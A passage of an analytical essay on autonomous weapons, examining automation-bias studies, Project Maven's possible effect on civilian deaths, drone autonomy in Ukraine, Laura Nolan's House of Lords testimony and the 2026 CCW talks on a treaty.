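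Experiments support Nolan's claims. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite signs that it is wrong.

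Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested a decision closer to Nolan's subject in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at that target. A robot gave a randomly generated opinion, after which they could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

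Neither experiment used soldiers with real weapons. Holbrook's participants were also relying on unreliable memories, so it was not foolish to defer to an adviser they assumed was competent. Still, the results agree with what happened with the Patriot crews, and I think Nolan is right that supervision is a weak safeguard.

She also told the Lords that eliminating automation bias is "probably a pipe dream", and admitted that she had put a bug into her code a week earlier by accepting bad advice from ChatGPT. Reducing the bias is more realistic. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. The army now teaches Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley says it has not made their training much longer.

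All this makes it harder to rely on human approval of each strike to make AI targeting safe. An Israeli intelligence source said of Lavender, a system that suggested people in Gaza as targets, that he spent about 20 seconds on each and added nothing except "a stamp of approval", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Lavender is a decision aid because a person approved each target, but someone who approves targets this way is hardly making a decision. Nolan recommended keeping people actively involved in the work wherever possible, rather than leaving them to watch a machine do it.

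### Civilian deaths after Maven

Project Maven is a decision aid too. The best attempt so far to measure what happened to civilians after its arrival comes from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published with The Intercept on 18 November, looked at Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged US strikes there since 2007, so he could compare the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives these figures:

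| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

(The last row is calculated from the first two.) Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the greater number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

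Maven may have contributed to either, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both numbers without AI. There is no comparison area where the rules changed and Maven was absent, and the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used it. The article says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible.

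Its subheading says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who promised both, but the figures are not evidence that Maven increased harm either.

The article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which took over from Google, replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The US military did answer questions about another case, an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It accepted that it had killed a civilian. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify the targets of more than 85 strikes. Asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI use, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of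 those strikes. If that is true, the military cannot do the study that would settle the question.

Individual cases show more about how mistakes happen. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

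The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a different cause for a 2026 strike on an Iranian school. Central Command's preliminary finding was that intelligence maps still failed to show the building, once part of a military base, as a school. It had gone on to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error, and old maps could mislead a human planner too, but AI makes targeting faster. One official said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A team of 20 people sharing those equally would have 72 seconds for each, which is not long to find out that a map is wrong.

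Decision aids might also spare civilians. Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that AI could help militaries reduce civilian casualties. Militaries would have to use the time they save to check for civilians, but in Somalia the number of strikes more than doubled.

### Autonomous targeting in combat

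Drones in Ukraine provide the clearest evidence that autonomy can make weapons more effective. Kateryna Bondar reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The hit rate rose mainly because these drones can finish the last stretch of their flight even when jamming cuts off the pilot.

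These figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial. They do count against any blanket claim that autonomy makes weapons less reliable. But a pilot usually picks the target and the software then follows it, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon as Nolan uses the term. A higher hit rate means that the drone more often strikes what the pilot chose. It doesn't measure how well software would choose targets, and the military gets much of the benefit without giving software that choice.

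Evidence on weapons that choose their own targets is much more limited. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that it described as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed anyone on its own. Weapons that target people have no record comparable to Patriot's, with known numbers of correct and mistaken engagements, so neither Nolan nor those who expect such weapons to spare civilians can cite a battlefield error rate.

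## Her testimony, the treaty she asks for and what states decided

Nolan had briefed UN diplomats in New York and Geneva by the time The Guardian interviewed her in 2019. The BBC also interviewed her that year. In 2020 she spoke to British Pugwash, part of an international movement of scientists concerned about weapons. She spoke at the CCW in 2021 and at EuroPython, a conference for programmers, in 2022. On 29 June 2023 she gave evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. In May 2026 Fortune interviewed her about tech workers.

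The Lords session is the most useful of these for learning what she wants, because the peers pressed her on it. She testified alongside Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, and Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge who also co-ordinated technology developers for the UK branch of the campaign. Yusef, not Nolan, gave several of the replies to the campaign's critics that day.

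### What she wants

In 2019 Nolan told The Guardian that states should outlaw killer robots with the same type of treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or use such weapons, so the comparison suggests a total ban. But in the same interview she exempted missile defence, saying that people fully control it and somebody is accountable for it.

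Four years later Lord Hamilton asked her whether the coalition resembled the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and whether it wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons as an example to others. Nolan said no. The coalition wanted "a lot of limitations and regulation" and favoured a treaty or protocol legally binding the states that join it. She said the main question for regulation was whether such weapons "should be able to use humans as target profiles", which the coalition thought very dangerous. Lord Hamilton replied that he had taken the name Stop Killer Robots literally.

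Her position changed less than the words "ban" and "regulation" suggest, since she exempted missile defence both times. In 2019 she wanted to ban weapons outside meaningful human control, the campaign's standard that a person should understand and decide on each use of force well enough to answer for it. The Harpy drone would probably have failed that test. Under the position she later gave the Lords, it might stay legal, with limits on where and for how long it could search, because it targets radar.

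The later position also justifies the missile defence exemption better. Patriot in automatic mode is not under full human control, but its intended targets are missiles and aircraft, not individual people.

A rule against human target profiles would be fairly easy to state. Lawyers could ask whether a weapon's software contains a pattern meant to match a person, a narrower question than whether its user had enough control. But the rule does not follow from Nolan's engineering argument alone. It would ban a weapon confined to an enemy trench for a few minutes, where her argument is weakest. A weapon that targets trucks across a populated district would be regulated rather than banned, although her argument is strong there and the people in the trucks may be civilians.

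Yusef gave the Lords other reasons for a rule that singles out people. People move and change shape more than a large piece of metal does, and even airport scanners have trouble with them. Whether someone is a lawful target can change in an instant. She also considered it unethical to target people with autonomous weapons. These reasons justify the rule better than anything Nolan said about it in the session.

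Headlines about "killer robots" and the campaign itself both blur the distinction between a ban and regulation, so Lord Hamilton's mistake was easy to make. In November 2026 the campaign's website still asked visitors to lobby politicians for "a global ban on killer robots", on the same page as Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

### Does existing law suffice?

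The British government argued in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that existing legal mechanisms already prohibit the irresponsible and unethical conduct that worried the committee. The US largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian.

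Nolan's main answer was that the law requires commanders to anticipate harm that an autonomous weapon prevents them from anticipating. Taken strictly, her argument could help the government, because a commander who can't make the judgement the law requires may already be forbidden to attack. But each state reviews its own weapons and decides how much foresight is enough. A treaty could settle some of those cases in advance. Yusef said that without a treaty, guidelines "act on trust".

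Nolan also said that many weapons manufacturers would welcome clearer regulation because they do not know what they can build responsibly, ethically or legally. She had just advised the peers to take industry's opinions "with a pinch of salt", since much of industry was trying to sell them something. That caution also applies to manufacturers' support for regulation, because clear rules would make it easier to sell whatever remained legal.

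### What if Russia stays out?

Lord Hamilton asked whether any treaty would be viable without Russia. Yusef said it would, and Nolan did not address the question. Yusef argued that states make international law to set a standard, without expecting everyone to meet it, and that nobody can accuse a state of breaking a law that does not exist. The standard would also apply to parties that may not exist yet.

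The closest precedent is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, since an anti-personnel mine is an autonomous weapon that targets people. Most of the world's states joined it, although Russia, China and the US did not. This supports Yusef. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty without Russia can therefore work for many countries but be hard for Russia's neighbours to sustain.

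The British government also worried that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. Yusef's reply is about the value of having a standard, and doesn't address the disadvantage of being the only side to obey it. Nolan's narrower demand does more to meet the objection, because Britain could keep missile defence and, within limits, weapons that attack vehicles and radars. It would give up weapons that hunt people, and there is too little combat evidence to tell how large a sacrifice that would be.

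### Lord Houghton's case for gradual adoption

Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, complained that the committee wanted to make progress while its witnesses wanted to add complexity. He did not want policy to deny British forces an operational advantage, and asked the witnesses to agree that Britain should "proceed with caution" under two limits:

- The military would never field a weapon whose autonomous behaviour people could not understand or forecast, because a commander could not responsibly delegate to it.
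- Every weapon it did field would remain under meaningful human control, with human fail-safes, so that no machine could gather information, decide and attack entirely by itself.

He said that within those limits militaries could gradually find out whether machines could judge distinction and proportionality, while the commander who authorised the autonomy would stay legally responsible.

Enemark objected that only humans can make those judgements, so no amount of progress would qualify a machine to make them. Lord Houghton had a good reply: if that is true, gradual adoption will never reach the stage that worries Enemark, so his objection is no reason to stop the earlier stages.

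Nolan did not reject gradual adoption. She pointed out that people supervise machines badly, which weakens Lord Houghton's second limit, since he relied on people to step in. She also said that autonomy always adds risk and that militaries should not "sprinkle autonomy fairy dust" on everything. For example, she said, a commander would want to wait to attack a column of tanks until it was in a ravine, or somewhere else where the attack would have the most effect, and would lose that choice by letting a weapon attack on its own. This example is only partly convincing, because the commander could tell the weapon to attack only in the ravine. If militaries reserved autonomy for cases that justified the risk, she said, "we could absolutely address your point".

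Nolan and Lord Houghton disagreed less than the tone of the session suggests. His first limit, strictly applied, would exclude most of the weapons she objects to on engineering grounds. They differed mainly over who should enforce it. A government can relax its own policy whenever it likes, much as Google dropped its weapons pledge, but it has to withdraw from a treaty formally and publicly. The withdrawals from the mine ban show that governments will do this if they feel threatened enough.

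Yusef added that software updates are a problem for legal reviews as well as for tests, because states review a weapon's legality before they first use it.

Lord Houghton also pointed out that people already delegate the decision to fire to self-defence systems on some warships, because incoming weapons arrive too fast for a human to respond. Yusef answered that such a system reacts to a ballistic signature and does not have to weigh harm to civilians. Nolan said its operators are present, unlike those of a roaming weapon. Lord Houghton said he recognised the difference between a ship and a built-up area, but thought advances in technology might gradually widen the conditions in which such delegation was safe.

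### The Lords' report and the government's answer

The committee published its report on 1 December 2023 under the title *Proceed with Caution*, the phrase Lord Houghton had pressed on the witnesses. It asked the government to do several things:

- adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons
- commit to meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys
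- train operators well enough that they can override the system
- show Parliament that it can review weapons that go on learning after deployment

Nolan advised the peers not to base policy on the term "AI", whose meaning keeps shifting, and the committee later asked for a definition that did not depend on a particular technology. This does not show that her advice persuaded the committee, since she said she was echoing Enemark, and the committee noted that other states and organisations already used such definitions.

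The government replied in February 2024 and refused to adopt any definition. It said people in the debate tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, though it did not accuse the committee of intending this. It argued that such a ban would threaten British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also feared that a definition based on what a system *could* do might cover weapons whose autonomous functions the military had disabled.

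This last fear points to a weakness in Nolan's comparison with chemical weapons. Inspectors can find and count chemical shells, but they would have much more trouble telling whether a drone attacks on its own, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance. Any treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to rely more on investigating how states had used them.

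The government did accept meaningful human control, which it said it would ensure through "context-appropriate human involvement". A battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. Yusef had already criticised this phrase to the Lords for leaving open who decides what is appropriate, how anyone measures it and who checks. The government answered that controls have to vary with the weapon and its use. That reasonably describes military practice, but it gives outsiders little to hold the government to.

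### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The states in the CCW hold a review conference every five years. At the December 2021 conference, most of them wanted to negotiate new law. The conference instead produced what Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) called a vague mandate for ten days of expert meetings in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported that the experts were to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

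By the next conference, in November 2026, supporters of a treaty had become more numerous. An expert group had finished its work in September with a report that had been, in the words of Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), "significantly watered down", but a record number of states now backed negotiations on binding rules. How many depends on the question:

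| What states supported | Number |
| --- | --- |
| A UN resolution urging negotiations on "an instrument" | 163 |
| A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count | 98 |
| A strict negotiating mandate, in a joint call on 22 October | 50 |

The first figure comes from a 29 October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, which Løvold described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Only the US, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. But "an instrument" can be voluntary, so the vote does not show that 163 states wanted a treaty.

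Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. On the opening day he asked delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

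Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, drawing on Politico and NPR. The US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces what then happened to the text. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome, but the changes he lists are specific:

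| Stage | Proposed wording |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

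Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report back in 2028.

Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says more broadly that Russia and the US, both leading developers of these weapons, want fewer restrictions. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict mandate, but at the conference France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions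 in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

The word "elaborate" in the mandate matters less than it may seem. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But that mandate named a convention from the start, while this one leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. It still goes a little further than the experts' 2021 mandate, which gave them only "possible measures" to discuss. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

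Løvold and the Associated Press quote several campaigners on the outcome, but neither mentions Nolan, and there is no evidence that her work affected it.

Because the CCW decides by consensus, Russia or the US can block a binding text again in 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. Supporters of the mine ban did so in the 1990s and got their treaty within a few years. Russia and the US could not block a treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way, but it would bind them only if they joined.
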